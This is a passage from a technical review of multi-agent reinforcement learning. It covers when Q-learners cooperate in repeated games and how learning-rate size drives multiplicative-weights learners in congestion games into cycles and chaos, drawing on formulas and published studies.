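The thresholds come from equations that leave out sampling noise, like the large-batch limit that Barfuss and colleagues derived. Geng and colleagues compared the equation's predictions with simulated learning paths in the two-state Prisoner's Dilemma for each range of γ, and the outcomes matched. When γ was below c/b1, all paths led to defection. When it was above, pairs stayed cooperative if they began with a lot of cooperation in the good state, but ended in defection if they began with little. With an entropy bonus, pairs from different starting points converged on the cooperative outcome.

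These plots confirm which outcomes exist on either side of a threshold, but they do not show where the threshold is. Finding it would take simulations at many closely spaced values of γ. Testing the hysteresis would also require lowering γ and raising it again during a run.

Simulations in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* qualify the prediction of hysteresis. In a two-state game with benefits of 5 and 2 and a cost of 1, ε-greedy Q-learners began with estimates that favoured defection in both states. They updated these estimates after every 64 rounds, while ε fell from 1 to 0.01. Across 100 runs, they consistently learned to cooperate in both states, even though mutual defection is stable in the equations.

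The paper attributes the escape to sampling noise, which is stronger in smaller batches. Raising γ again may therefore restore cooperation after a delay when batches are small, but learners with very large batches keep defecting for longer than any practical training run.

All the paper's simulations used γ = 0.999, far above this game's thresholds of 0.2 and 0.333. They show that very patient learners can cooperate, but they do not test the values of γ at which cooperation should end.

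They also illustrate a weakness of conditional cooperation at such a high discount factor. When two Q-learners follow this convention at ε = 0.01, each cooperates by accident once in 200 rounds in the bad state. An agent that cooperates there therefore has a 1-in-200 chance of reaching a state that it values about 660 more. That is an expected gain of 3.3, more than three times what it loses by cooperating. Because the agents are so patient, they stop defecting in the bad state, and the convention breaks down.

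### Agents that remember the last round

Memory can replace the changing environment. A memory-one agent chooses its action based on what it and its partner did in the previous round, so it has four situations to learn about: both cooperated, both defected, only it defected, or only its partner did. The payoff matrix is the same in all four situations, but the partner's next action may differ between them.

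Two cooperative conventions can be stable. Under grim trigger, an agent cooperates only after mutual cooperation, so a single defection ends cooperation for good. Grim trigger is the counterpart of conditional cooperation in the two-state game. Under win-stay, lose-shift (also called Pavlov), an agent cooperates if both agents made the same choice in the last round and defects otherwise. After one agent defects, both defect for one round and then cooperate again.

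To find the discount factor that grim trigger needs, compare cooperating forever with defecting once. With DC again the payoff for defecting on a cooperator, and the other payoffs named in the same way, cooperating is worth CC/(1 − γ). Defecting is worth DC now and DD in every later round. Cooperating is better when

γ > (DC − CC)/(DC − DD)

Under win-stay, lose-shift, the two choices lead to different payoffs for only two rounds. Cooperating earns CC + γCC and defecting earns DC + γDD, so cooperating is better when

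γ > (DC − CC)/(CC − DD)

If cooperating costs c = 1 and gives the partner b = 3, the payoffs CC, CD, DC and DD are 2, −1, 3 and 0. The thresholds are then 1/3 for grim trigger and 1/2 for win-stay, lose-shift. In the familiar version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, with payoffs 3, 0, 5 and 1, they are 1/2 and 1. Since γ must be below 1, win-stay, lose-shift can never be stable in that version, because its penalty of one round of mutual defection is too small to offset the temptation payoff of 5.

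Tit-for-tat, which copies the partner's last action, is not a stable outcome of Q-learning at any γ. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* explains that the best reply to it is to always cooperate if γ > c/b and to always defect otherwise, so an agent learning against tit-for-tat has no incentive to adopt it.

### How Q-learners reach win-stay, lose-shift

A high discount factor makes cooperation possible, but learners that start out defecting still have to learn to cooperate. Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2023) prove that they can in *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*. Citing Usui and Ueda (2021) and Meylahn and Janssen (2022), they note that such learners can settle on only three symmetric policies: always defect, grim trigger, and win-stay, lose-shift. They then ask which of the three the learning process selects.

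Their agents learn by self-play, meaning that both players use and update the same table of estimates. In the simplest version the players do not explore at all. They begin by defecting in every situation, and their starting estimates have to be optimistic in a precise sense. For payoffs of 2, −1, 3 and 0 and γ = 0.8, the main conditions are:

- The estimate for cooperating after mutual defection must lie between 0, the value of defecting forever, and 4.44.
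- The estimate for cooperating after mutual cooperation must lie between 4.44 and 10, the value of cooperating forever. It must also exceed the estimate for defecting after mutual defection.

Alternating between mutual defection and mutual cooperation, starting with defection, has a value of 4.44. To see why this matters, suppose the agents' estimates after mutual defection are 2 for cooperating and 5 for defecting, and after mutual cooperation are 6 for cooperating and 7 for defecting.

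At first both agents defect, earn nothing, and lower their estimate for defecting after mutual defection. With a learning rate of 0.1, this estimate falls below 2 after 46 rounds, and they try cooperating. After mutual cooperation they still prefer to defect, so for a while they alternate between cooperating and defecting. Their estimate for defecting after mutual cooperation falls from 7 toward 4.44. It drops below 6 after six more rounds, and from then on they cooperate every time.

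With less optimistic initial estimates, the agents would not settle into cooperation. If the estimate for cooperating after mutual defection started at −1, they would never try it. If the estimate for cooperating after mutual cooperation started at 4, they would alternate between cooperation and defection forever. The discount factor is 0.8 in all three cases, so knowing that γ exceeds the threshold is not enough to forecast cooperation.

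Bertrand and colleagues extend the proof to agents that explore. For any tolerated failure probability δ, the agents reach a cooperative policy with probability at least 1 − δ if ε is small enough and the learning rate satisfies

α ≤ C log(1/ε)/log(1/δ)

where C is a constant. The number of rounds this takes is proportional to 1/α. The theorem counts the alternating policy as cooperative too, so it does not guarantee cooperation in every round. Nor does it say how long the agents will keep cooperating.

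In the simulations at γ = 0.6, smaller values of α and ε made cooperation more likely, as the theorem suggests. At ε = 0.2, no run reached cooperation, because exploration disrupts win-stay, lose-shift too often for the policy to remain stable. The threshold formula for γ assumes that exploration is rare, so it can wrongly predict cooperation at higher ε.

Self-play makes the problem much easier because two players that share a table and do not explore always take the same action, so neither ever exploits the other. Bertrand and colleagues acknowledge that their proof depends on this assumption. They point to simulations in which separate learners switch among several strategies but play win-stay, lose-shift most of the time.

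In *Emergence of Cooperation in Two-agent Repeated Games with Reinforcement Learning*, Ding, Zheng and colleagues (2023) simulated two Q-learners, each with its own table of estimates that began near zero. Cooperation emerged when the agents had a high discount factor and a low learning rate, which makes old experience fade slowly. Both then behaved much like win-stay, lose-shift players. When the learning rate was too high or the discount factor too low, the agents first became tolerant of their partner's defections, and eventually both always defected. Ding and colleagues suggest that this tolerance could be an early warning that cooperation is about to fail.

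They describe cooperative patterns of play that gradually lose stability as the discount factor γ falls or the learning rate α rises. The effect of the exploration rate ε depends on which patterns are present. The threshold for win-stay, lose-shift contains neither α nor ε. For separate learners that update after every round, the discount factor at which cooperation fails therefore also depends on how fast they learn.

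## Where the equation and the algorithm part

Most of the thresholds calculated so far come from equations that differ from ordinary Q-learning in two ways. In the equations, agents update their estimates for all actions at every step, but an ordinary Q-learner updates only the estimate for the action it just played. The equations also use exact average rewards, whereas a real learner sees a limited number of rewards that depend on chance. Either difference can change where the agents end up.

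### Rarely played actions

An agent that cooperates in one round out of a hundred updates its estimate for defecting 99 times as often as its estimate for cooperating. If cooperating becomes more rewarding, the estimate for cooperating is slow to reflect the change.

Kianercy and Galstyan avoided this problem by assuming that the agent samples its actions within each short interval and updates its estimates from the averages. They warn in a footnote that, without this assumption, rarely played actions get few updates, and they suggest scaling each update by how often the agent plays the action. Goll and colleagues overlook this footnote when they list the paper among those that do not mention the discrepancy.

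Kaisers and Tuyls (2010) found that simulated Q-learners departed from the standard equation because of the uneven updates, and changed the algorithm to match the equation. In their frequency-adjusted Q-learning, an agent that has played action a multiplies its learning rate α by β/p(a), capped at 1. Since the agent plays a with probability p(a), the average step is αβ for every action played with probability at least β. Leslie and Collins had used a similar correction in 2005.

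The correction makes learning slower because β has to be small. With β = 0.01, the average step is a hundredth of α. The correction also stops working for actions with a probability below β. An action that the agent plays once in 1,000 rounds gets only a tenth of the intended updates. In the stag hunt at T = 0.1, hunters who have settled on defection cooperate about twice in a billion rounds, a probability far below any practical β.

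### A model with four variables

Goll and colleagues kept the algorithm and changed the model. They replaced each random update with its average:

Q(a) ← Q(a) + α p(a) [ r(a) + γ max Q − Q(a) ]

Here r(a) is the expected reward of action a given the partner's current policy. The factor p(a) is the probability that the agent plays a and therefore updates its estimate. Two agents with two actions each have four estimates between them, so this rule (a map, in dynamical systems terms) has four variables.

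The rest points are the same as before. At a rest point the bracket is zero for each action, so Q(a) = r(a) + γ max Q. Because the last term is the same for both actions, the gap between the estimates equals the gap between the expected rewards, and the softmax rule again gives a quantal response equilibrium. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 3, 0, 5 and 1, agents with T = 1 are at rest when both cooperate with probability 0.227, whatever the discount factor.

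Away from a rest point, the current policies no longer determine what happens next. Suppose an agent has T = 1 and γ = 0.8, and its partner always defects. The agent defects 90 per cent of the time if its estimates are 0 for cooperating and 2.2 for defecting, and also if they are 10 and 12.2. In the first case both estimates are too low, and the one for defecting rises faster because the agent plays that action more, so the gap grows by 0.33α per step. In the second case both are too high, the one for defecting falls faster, and the gap shrinks by 1.27α. The standard equation has the gap shrinking by 1.2α in both cases. A model that tracks only policies must make the same prediction for both agents, so it cannot describe ordinary Q-learning.

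### Cooperation that lasts two million steps

Goll and colleagues ran ordinary Q-learning in this Prisoner's Dilemma with α = 0.01, T = 1 and γ = 0.8. In one run, the agents initially cooperated with probabilities 0.9 and 0.7, and each agent's two estimates were centred on zero. Under the standard equation, their probabilities of cooperating would settle near 0.23 within a few hundred steps. Instead, the agents moved to almost complete mutual cooperation and stayed there for about two million steps. Then cooperation broke down, and the agents eventually began to oscillate without end.

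The long cooperative stretch is metastable, meaning that it looks settled but does not last. Permanent mutual cooperation is worth 3/(1 − 0.8) = 15, far more than the agents' first estimates. As they cooperate, their estimate for cooperating climbs toward 15, which makes them cooperate even more. They soon stop defecting almost entirely, so they rarely collect the evidence that would raise their estimate for defecting to its correct value of 5 + 0.8 × 15 = 17.

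The map also gives the length of the wait. If an agent's estimate for cooperating is 15 and its estimate for defecting is lower by g, it defects with a probability of about exp(−g) at T = 1. Each defection closes a fraction α of the remaining distance to 17, which is 2 + g. The time until the agent starts to defect regularly is therefore roughly

exp(g) / (α(2 + g))

In the run that started at 0.9 and 0.7, g calculated from the map is about 12.4 for the second agent once cooperation is established. With that value, the formula gives 1.7 million steps, close to the two million in the simulation.

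The formula also resolves an inconsistency in the preprint. For two agents that both start at 0.9 in the deterministic map, the text gives a wait of four billion steps, but a figure caption gives 40 million. Here g is about 15.7 and the formula gives 36 million, so the caption is right. At γ = 0.97, mutual cooperation is worth 100 and g is close to 100, so no simulation could run long enough for cooperation to end.

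These agents are not reciprocating. If one switched to permanent defection, the other would keep cooperating for more than a thousand rounds while its estimate fell from 15, and its partner could exploit it throughout.

The starting estimates determine whether such a phase occurs. Goll and colleagues also started agents with estimates around 25, the value of earning 5 in every round forever. These agents had no metastable phases. When both estimates are too high, playing an action lowers its estimate and makes the other action more attractive, so the agents keep trying both.

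During a metastable phase, you can't tell from the cooperation rate that anything is changing. Goll and colleagues recommend watching all the estimates, since the neglected action's estimate may still be drifting. They also suggest that ε-greedy exploration can reduce the problem. With ε = 0.1, an agent choosing between two actions plays each one, on average, at least once every 20 rounds, however low that action's estimate, so no estimate can lag for millions of steps.

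### Oscillation at high discount factors

At T = 1, the rest point at 0.227 is stable in the map for discount factors up to about 0.75. At that value it goes through a supercritical Neimark–Sacker bifurcation, in which a rest point of a step-by-step rule becomes unstable and a stable closed loop appears around it. Above the critical value, any two agents that are not exactly alike end up circling on the loop. Real learners always differ slightly, because each draws its own actions at random.

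The oscillation arises because estimates lag behind their correct values. Suppose γ = 0.8 and agent 2 almost always defects. Agent 1's estimates then approach 4 for cooperating and 5 for defecting, and it cooperates 27 per cent of the time. With such a partner, agent 2's estimates should be 9.1 for cooperating and 10.4 for defecting, and it would then cooperate 22 per cent of the time. But agent 2 rarely cooperates, so its estimate for cooperating stays too low for a long time. In a run that started from cooperation probabilities of 0.5 and 0.48, this phase lasted about 70,000 steps.

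When agent 2's estimate catches up, agent 2 begins to cooperate, which makes both of agent 1's actions more rewarding. Agent 1 defects more often than it cooperates, so its estimate for defecting rises first, and it almost stops cooperating. That makes defecting less rewarding for agent 2, which then cooperates more. The agents have now swapped roles, and the process repeats with a shorter period.

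A high γ makes the lag worse because a lasting change of 1 in the reward per round changes the correct estimates by 1/(1 − γ), or 5 when γ = 0.8. Linearising the map near a rest point shows how γ and T combine. Let p be the probability of the action that both agents play more often. Let F be how much more that action earns when the partner cooperates instead of defecting, and let G be the same difference for the other action. For small learning rates, the rest points considered here lose stability when γ exceeds

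[ 1 − (p(1 − p)/T)(pF − (1 − p)G) ] / p

For the Prisoner's Dilemma at T = 1, p is 0.773, F is 4 and G is 3. This gives a critical γ of 0.746, which agrees with Goll and colleagues' numerical result. At T = 0.3, the critical value is about 0.64. At T = 10, the formula gives a value above 1, so the rest point is stable at every discount factor.

*Explaining Metastable Cooperation in Independent Multi-Agent Boltzmann Q-Learning* (Goll, Barfuss and Heitzig, 2026), the journal version of this work, reports the same bifurcation. Goll's thesis, *Analysis of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning from a Statistical Physics Perspective* (2026), extends the findings to learners that remember both agents' last actions.

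### A lower tipping temperature in the stag hunt

The same correction affects the stag hunt with payoffs 4, 0, 3 and 2. In the standard equation, cooperation disappears at T ≈ 0.321 and γ has no effect. The map has the same cooperative rest point up to that temperature, but the point can become unstable at a lower temperature. For cooperating hunters, F is 4 and G is 1, and the formula gives the following temperatures.

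| Discount factor | Temperature at which cooperation becomes unstable |
|---|---|
| Standard equation, any γ | 0.321 |
| Map, γ = 0 | 0.319 |
| Map, γ = 0.5 | 0.276 |
| Map, γ = 0.8 | 0.217 |
| Map, γ = 0.9 | 0.185 |

Suppose two hunters with γ = 0.8 cooperate a little less for a while. Their rewards from cooperating fall, and their estimate of its value falls by up to five times as much. Their estimate for defecting should fall too, because the future is now worth less whichever action they take. But near the critical temperature they defect only about once in 85 rounds, so this estimate barely changes. Defecting then looks better than it is, and they cooperate even less.

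This changes an earlier forecast about exploration schedules. When the temperature rises from T = 0.1 to 0.3 and then returns to 0.1, hunters keep cooperating under the standard equation, but in the map with γ = 0.8 they tip into defection at 0.3 and keep defecting after the temperature falls. A designer can avoid most of the difference by treating each round as a separate episode, which removes the future term, as setting γ = 0 would. These temperatures are predictions from average updates, and only runs of the algorithm can confirm them.

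Even when two update rules have the same stable outcomes, learners may reach them from different starting points. *Soft Decentralized Expected SARSA* (2026) gives an example from the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with one round of memory. Its agents move their policies gradually toward the action with the highest estimated value. The size of these steps does not affect which equilibria exist, but it changes their basins of attraction and so the probability of learning each one.

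### Cycles that noise keeps alive

The second difference is the randomness of real rewards, which averaging the updates removes. The randomness can matter even when the average motion is correct. In the Prisoner's Dilemma at T = 1 and γ = 0.7, just below the bifurcation, the map spirals into the rest point. With α = 0.01, each turn takes about 3,000 steps and shrinks the swings by about 40 per cent, so they practically vanish after ten turns.

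In the algorithm, chance rewards keep pushing the agents away from the rest point, and each push starts a new spiral, so the swings never die out. A linear estimate puts their typical size at about five percentage points around the average cooperation rate of 23 per cent. An experimenter who saw these irregular cycles at γ = 0.7 could easily place the bifurcation at too low a value of γ.

In Galla's *Intrinsic noise in game dynamical learning* (2009), agents play a finite number of rounds between updates, and the resulting noise can sustain cycles that the deterministic equation would damp out. Barfuss and colleagues acknowledge that sampling noise can significantly change long-run behaviour.

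*Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners* (Meylahn and Schäfer, 2026) describes a later model by Galla (2011) in which each agent chooses to always cooperate, always defect or play tit-for-tat for a fixed period. Noise can make these learners cycle between cooperation and defection. Defecting is profitable against partners who always cooperate, but tit-for-tat limits a defector's gains. Once most agents reciprocate, always cooperating earns as much as tit-for-tat, so it can spread again and make defecting profitable. A 2010 model that also included the strategy win-stay, lose-shift produced similar cycles.

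### Switching between conventions

Noise can also move learners between stable outcomes when there are several. Meylahn and Schäfer studied ε-greedy Q-learners with one round of memory in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Because the learning and exploration rates stay constant, the agents never settle permanently. Meylahn and Schäfer proved that, if the learning rate is small enough, the agents keep returning to every pair of strategies in which each is a best response to some strategy. For such learners, the useful forecast is the share of time they spend cooperating.

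To make their forecast, Meylahn and Schäfer compare the stability of win-stay, lose-shift with that of permanent defection. An agent leaves a convention only if the order of its two estimates reverses in at least one situation. This is most likely where the gap between the estimates is smallest, so they measure stability by that gap.

When exploration is rare, the gaps are easy to work out. In a pair that always defects, cooperating once costs DD − CD and changes nothing afterwards. Under win-stay, lose-shift, the smallest gap occurs after mutual cooperation. Defecting there gains DC − CC at once and loses γ(CC − DD) in the next round. The gap for win-stay, lose-shift is the larger of the two when

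γ > (DC − CC + DD − CD)/(CC − DD)

Win-stay, lose-shift is stable in a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 8, 0, 10 and 1 when γ is above 2/7 (0.29), but it is more stable than defection only when γ is above 3/7 (0.43). More exploration raises both thresholds. At ε = 0.1, the first is about 0.35 and the second, by Meylahn and Schäfer's full formula, is 0.54. When γ is between these values, noisy learners can therefore find a cooperative convention and still spend most of their time defecting.

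If cooperating lowers a player's payoff by c and raises the partner's by b, win-stay, lose-shift first becomes stable at c/(b − c). The threshold for rare exploration is twice that, 2c/(b − c). With b = 3 and c = 1, the two values are 1/2 and 1, so by this rule cooperation never dominates in that game.

Meylahn and Schäfer tested the rule in 13,680 combinations of payoffs, discount factor, learning rate and exploration rate. For each, they ran the algorithm for 200 million rounds from ten sets of starting estimates. They scored the rule on a scale where 1 is perfect and a rule that always gives the same answer gets at most 0.5. Their rule scored between 0.91 and 0.92 for every combination of learning rate and exploration rate. Shifting the threshold in either direction lowered the score. This is much stronger evidence than a few matching learning paths, because it tests where the boundary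 lies.

The rule predicts the end of defection better than the start of full cooperation. It scored about 0.95 on whether mutual defection filled less than half of the rounds, but only 0.6 to 0.7 on whether mutual cooperation filled at least half. Near the boundary, one agent cooperated while the other defected in a considerable share of rounds, and each agent took both roles about equally often. Grim trigger, which is stable in the noise-free theory for many of these settings, was practically absent.

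The test covers only fast, noisy learners, with α and ε between 0.1 and 0.2. When both were much smaller, runs from different starting estimates often had not reached the same mix of strategies after 200 million rounds. In that range the outcome still depends on the starting estimates, so a forecast based on long-run shares of time does not apply. The rule also leaves out α and any difference between conventions in the size of the fluctuations.

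### When noise raises cooperation

Noise helps cooperation if it dislodges learners from defection more easily than from a cooperative convention. Barfuss and Meylahn (2022), in *Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation*, studied this effect in ε-greedy learners that play the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with one round of memory. Random fluctuations in learning doubled the final rate of cooperation, to as much as 80 per cent. The agents also needed a high discount factor, a low exploration rate and a small learning rate. Barfuss and Meylahn point out a trade-off between making cooperation likely and reaching it in a reasonable time.

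Another example is the two-state game, where ε-greedy learners that updated after every 64 rounds escaped from defection. A forecast from the noise-free equation would have been too pessimistic in both cases. Such a forecast can also be too optimistic, for example when win-stay, lose-shift is stable but defection is more stable. For one-shot games, *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* derives a condition under which weak noise selects mutual cooperation. The condition depends on how much the payoffs vary as well as on the gaps between them, because more variable payoffs make the estimates fluctuate more.

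### Which equation fits which learner

The choice of model depends first on how the agents update their estimates.

| Learner | Model to use | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax Q-learning with large batches | Batch equation | Every action occurs many times in each batch |
| Frequency-adjusted Q-learning | Standard Q-learning equation | Small steps, and every action has a probability above β |
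| Softmax Q-learning, one update per round, one state | Goll and colleagues' map | Small learning rate, and the starting estimates are known |
| ε-greedy Q-learning with one round of memory and constant noise | Meylahn and Schäfer's rule | Runs from different starting estimates reach the same mix of strategies |

Before relying on any of these models, it is worth checking four things.

- **Batch size.** The batch equation needs roughly 1,000 to 10,000 plays per batch, a range that Goll and colleagues take from Barfuss (2022). The rarest action matters more than the total. In a batch of 1,000, an agent almost certainly updates an action that it plays 1 per cent of the time. If it plays the action once in 10,000 rounds, it has only about a 10 per cent chance of updating it.
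- **Starting values.** For an agent that updates after every round, the starting policy is not enough. Two agents with the same policy can move in opposite directions if one has higher estimates, so a forecast needs the estimates themselves.
- **Discount factor.** A one-state forecast that ignores γ is safe for large batches and frequency-adjusted updates. For ordinary Q-learning it is safe only if γ is zero or the map gives the same answer.
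- **Run length.** A run has to be long enough for the estimate of the least-played action to stop drifting. With softmax exploration at temperature T, the wait grows roughly as exp(g/T), where g is the gap between the two estimates. If that is longer than the planned run, the starting estimates will decide the result. A much longer run may bring switches between conventions, which none of the noise-free equations can forecast.

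## The learning rate: from convergence to cycling and chaos

In the continuous Q-learning equation, a learning rate shared by all agents changes only how fast they learn. But real updates have a finite size, and a large one can carry agents past an equilibrium where they would otherwise have settled. Forecasting this kind of transition requires analyzing the discrete update.

### Two routes and one map

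The standard example is a congestion game, in which an action costs more when more agents choose it. Every day, N travellers choose between two routes. If a share x takes route 1, the cost to each traveller is k₁Nx on route 1 and k₂N(1 − x) on route 2. The two costs are equal at the equilibrium share b = k₂/(k₁ + k₂).

The travellers learn by multiplicative weights update, a common rule in machine learning and game theory. After each day they multiply the probability of each route by exp(−α · cost), where α is the learning rate, and rescale the results to sum to 1. Only the difference between the costs matters, so the log-odds of taking route 1 follow a simple rule:

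new log-odds = old log-odds − a(x − b), with a = α(k₁ + k₂)N

Written for the share itself, this is the map

x′ = x / [x + (1 − x) exp(a(x − b))]

The effective step a measures how strongly the travellers react when traffic departs from the equilibrium. Doubling the number of travellers doubles the costs, so it has the same effect as doubling the learning rate. Growth in demand can therefore make a stable system unstable, even if nobody has changed the algorithm.

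### The stability condition

Suppose the share is a small distance d above b. Near b, a change in the share corresponds to a change in the log-odds that is 1/(b(1 − b)) times as large. The update lowers the log-odds by ad, so it lowers the share by ab(1 − b)d. The new distance from b is

d · [1 − ab(1 − b)]

The distance shrinks only if the bracket lies between −1 and 1, which requires

ab(1 − b) < 2

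When the product is below 1, the share approaches b from one side. When the product is between 1 and 2, the share overshoots b by less each day, and when it is above 2, by more each day. For this map a local test is sufficient, because Falniowski and Mertikopoulos show that a stable equilibrium attracts every starting share strictly between 0 and 1.

*Multiplicative weights in monotropic games* (Avramopoulos, 2014) gives an example well beyond the limit. The delay on one route equals its share of the traffic, x, the delay on the other is ten times its share, and the learning rate is 5. Then a = 55, b = 0.909 and the product ab(1 − b) is about 4.5, so a small deviation from equilibrium changes sign and grows about 3.5-fold each day.

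If the travellers start evenly split, the expensive route costs ten times as much as the cheap one on the first day, so practically everyone takes the cheap route for the next four days. The cheap route's share then goes to 93, 83 and 99.7 per cent.

Avramopoulos also gives an orbit of period three, in which the map cycles through three shares. One such orbit goes from 73.0 per cent to 99.998 per cent, then to 99.7 per cent and back to 73.0 per cent.

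### Why period three implies chaos

In 1975 Li and Yorke proved that a continuous map of an interval with an orbit of period three has orbits of every period, and a large set of starting points whose paths never settle into any cycle. Avramopoulos's example shows how the argument works. The three shares in the orbit are the endpoints of two intervals, a lower one from 73.0 to 99.7 per cent and an upper one from 99.7 to 99.998 per cent.

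One update sends the two ends of the lower interval to 99.998 and 73.0. Since the map is continuous, points inside that interval land on every share in between, which covers both intervals. The ends of the upper interval go to 73.0 and 99.7, so its points land on every share in the lower interval. A path can therefore go from the lower interval to either interval, and from the upper interval to the lower.

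So for any sequence of "lower" and "upper" without two "uppers" in a row, some starting share produces it. There are 144 such sequences over ten days and 17,711 over twenty. Repeating sequences give orbits of every period. One can use sequences that never repeat to build an uncountable set of starting shares in which any two paths come arbitrarily close together and move apart again infinitely often, a property called Li–Yorke chaos.

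The theorem doesn't establish how common such starting points are. They can be so rare that a random start would almost never hit one, while nearly every path settles into a stable cycle. Errors grow about eightfold on each circuit of the example's period-three orbit, so the orbit is unstable and a simulation would not settle on it. Li–Yorke chaos is therefore weaker evidence of unpredictability than a positive Lyapunov exponent measured along typical paths.

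### From two players to a large population

*Multiplicative Weights Update with Constant Step-Size in Congestion Games* (Palaiopanos, Panageas and Piliouras, 2017) proved that cycles and chaos can occur with only two players. If both players leave a crowded route at once, they crowd the other one. With equal route costs and a = 10, the product is 2.5, and each player's probability of taking route 1 alternates between 14.5 and 85.5 per cent. With costs in a ratio of 1 to 1.4 and a = 24, the product is 4.5, and the map has an orbit of period three.

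Both examples require the players to start with identical probabilities. If one player is slightly more likely to take route 1, the gap between their log-odds widens at every step until they settle on different routes. Ordinary sampling noise would be enough to separate them. This doesn't happen in a large population, because no single traveller affects the costs and everyone reacts to the same traffic.

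In *The route to chaos in routing games*, Chotibut, Falniowski and colleagues (2019) studied how such a population behaves as demand grows. When b = 0.7, the equilibrium loses stability at a ≈ 9.5. At a = 12, the share alternates between 46 and 94 per cent. This two-day cycle loses stability at a ≈ 12.9, and a four-day cycle replaces it. The cycle length keeps doubling at ever closer values of a, and then the motion becomes chaotic.

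If the two routes are identical, the sequence stops at the first doubling. Above a = 8, almost every starting share leads to a two-day cycle, and chaos never appears. But any difference between the routes always leads to Li–Yorke chaos when demand is high enough.

### Average traffic and social cost

The long-run average share is exactly b whether the system settles, cycles or behaves chaotically, so average traffic does not distinguish these cases. Over a long period, the total change in the log-odds is −a times the sum of the daily values of x − b. Because the log-odds stay within fixed bounds, the average of x − b must go to zero.

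The travellers still pay for the fluctuations. Total cost depends on the square of the traffic on each route, and its average relative to the optimum is

1 + (variance of x) / (b(1 − b))

At b = 0.7 and a = 12, the travel cost is 27 per cent higher than at the equilibrium. When the routes are identical and demand is very high, nearly everyone crowds onto the same route each day, and the cost approaches twice the optimum.

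Economists often judge such systems by the price of anarchy, the cost of the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible cost. This ratio equals 1 in this game at every level of demand, so it can't be used to predict the extra cost.

### Rules that share a limit

The replicator equation predicts convergence in these games at any learning rate. Falniowski and Mertikopoulos compared three discrete rules that all follow this equation when steps are tiny. They used a two-action game in which players receive a payoff only when they choose different actions.

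The first rule is a biological model in which types multiply according to their fitness. In the second, an agent compares its payoff with that of a randomly chosen agent and copies the better action with a probability proportional to the difference. The third is multiplicative weights. The table lists the step sizes at which each rule's behaviour changes when the equilibrium share is 0.45, with payoffs scaled so that a equals the step size.

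| Rule | Equilibrium loses stability | Second doubling | Period three found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological competition | never | never | never |
| Imitation | 8.1 | 10.5 | 12.5 |
| Multiplicative weights | 8.1 | about 25 | about 55.5 |

Under the biological rule, each update multiplies the distance from equilibrium by a factor between 0 and 1, whatever the step size, so the population never overshoots. Imitation always converges if the equilibrium share is below 1/3 or above 2/3, because the rule isn't defined for steps large enough to destabilise the equilibrium. Imitation can become chaotic for shares near 1/2, even at exactly 1/2, where multiplicative weights only alternates. A forecast for one rule therefore can't be carried over to another, even if the two have the same continuous limit.

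Palaiopanos and colleagues found a similar contrast between two versions of multiplicative weights. One multiplies each probability by (1 − ε)^cost, which is the exponential rule with α = ln(1/(1 − ε)). The other, a linear version, multiplies it by 1 − ε · cost, and they proved that it converges in every congestion game at any permitted learning rate.

But the two versions they compare take steps of different sizes at the same ε. In the game with equal costs, they set ε just below 1, which makes the exponential factor exp(−10 · cost) and the linear factor about 1 − cost. The linear factor must stay positive, which rules out steps as large as those that destabilise the exponential version. The biological rule is better evidence that the form of the update matters, because it uses the linear form with payoffs instead of costs and converges at any step size.

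*Follow-the-Regularized-Leader Routes to Chaos in Routing Games* (Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues, 2021) extended the threshold to a family of algorithms. Each day, these algorithms choose the probabilities that minimise past costs, multiplied by the learning rate, plus a penalty that keeps the probabilities away from 0 and 1. The equilibrium is stable when a is below twice the curvature of the penalty at b. An entropy penalty gives multiplicative weights, with a threshold of 8.4 at b = 0.61. A logarithmic barrier, which penalises extreme probabilities more heavily, raises the threshold to 18.5. Under all these penalties, unequal routes still lead to chaos once a is large enough.

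They also constructed a penalty for which learning can become chaotic even though the equilibrium passes the local test. At b = 0.61 and a = 3.25, the equilibrium is stable because a is below the threshold of about 3.28. Learners that start close enough to the equilibrium converge to it, but in simulations others ended up in chaotic motion. An experiment that disturbed the equilibrium only slightly would therefore miss the chaos.

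### Shrinking and adaptive steps

One remedy is to reduce the learning rate over time. If α falls as 1/√n, where n is the number of days, a eventually drops below its threshold and the travellers converge. With k₁ + k₂ = 1, b = 0.7 and 1,000 travellers, this takes about 11,000 days. With ten times as many travellers, it takes a hundred times as long. Chotibut and colleagues point out that if the population also grows in proportion to √n, from a high enough level, the system stays chaotic forever.

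They cite simulations by Appavoo and co-authors as practical support. When twenty devices chose among three wireless networks, multiplicative weights failed to settle and did worse than a simple greedy method. But in a follow-up, the same group attributed these results to slow stabilisation, so the simulations don't test the predicted threshold.

Learning rates that respond to experience don't remove the problem either. In *Chaos Persists in Large-Scale Multi-Agent Learning Despite Adaptive Learning Rates*, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, Metaxas and colleagues (2023) let travellers take large steps when the two routes had been about equally good on average, and smaller steps when one had been clearly better. They proved that Li–Yorke chaos persists in large populations.

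The averaging argument helps explain why. The average difference between the routes' costs goes to zero over time, even when the motion is chaotic, so travellers who follow this scheme end up using their highest learning rate. The theorem requires learning rates to stay above a fixed positive minimum, so it doesn't cover rates that shrink to zero.

More complicated learners can also reverse the usual pattern. *Risk-Sensitive Learning in Population Games under Extreme Events* (Metaxas and Sapsis, 2026) adds a rare disaster, such as a serious accident, to one of the routes. The travellers share a belief about its probability, which they adjust gradually, and add the perceived risk to the route's cost, so the map has two variables, the traffic share and the belief.

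Their numerical analysis found stable equilibria that coexist with periodic and chaotic motion, so passing the local test no longer guarantees convergence from every starting point. At large learning rates, the behaviour became periodic and predictable, whereas the one-variable map tends toward chaos. The average share still converged to its equilibrium value.

### Cooperation games

Overshooting requires an equilibrium that learners can approach from both sides, and the Prisoner's Dilemma has none. With the usual payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 1, defecting always earns at least 1 more than cooperating, so multiplicative weights lowers the log-odds of cooperating by at least the step size α in every round. Cooperation therefore dies out at any step size, and larger steps make it die out faster.

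The stag hunt has a mixed equilibrium at 2/3, but learners move away from it. For two identical hunters the map is increasing, so they can't jump from one side of 2/3 to the other, however large the step. By the same kind of calculation, settled cooperation between large-batch Q-learners in the stag hunt remains stable up to T ≈ 0.321 at every learning rate up to 1.

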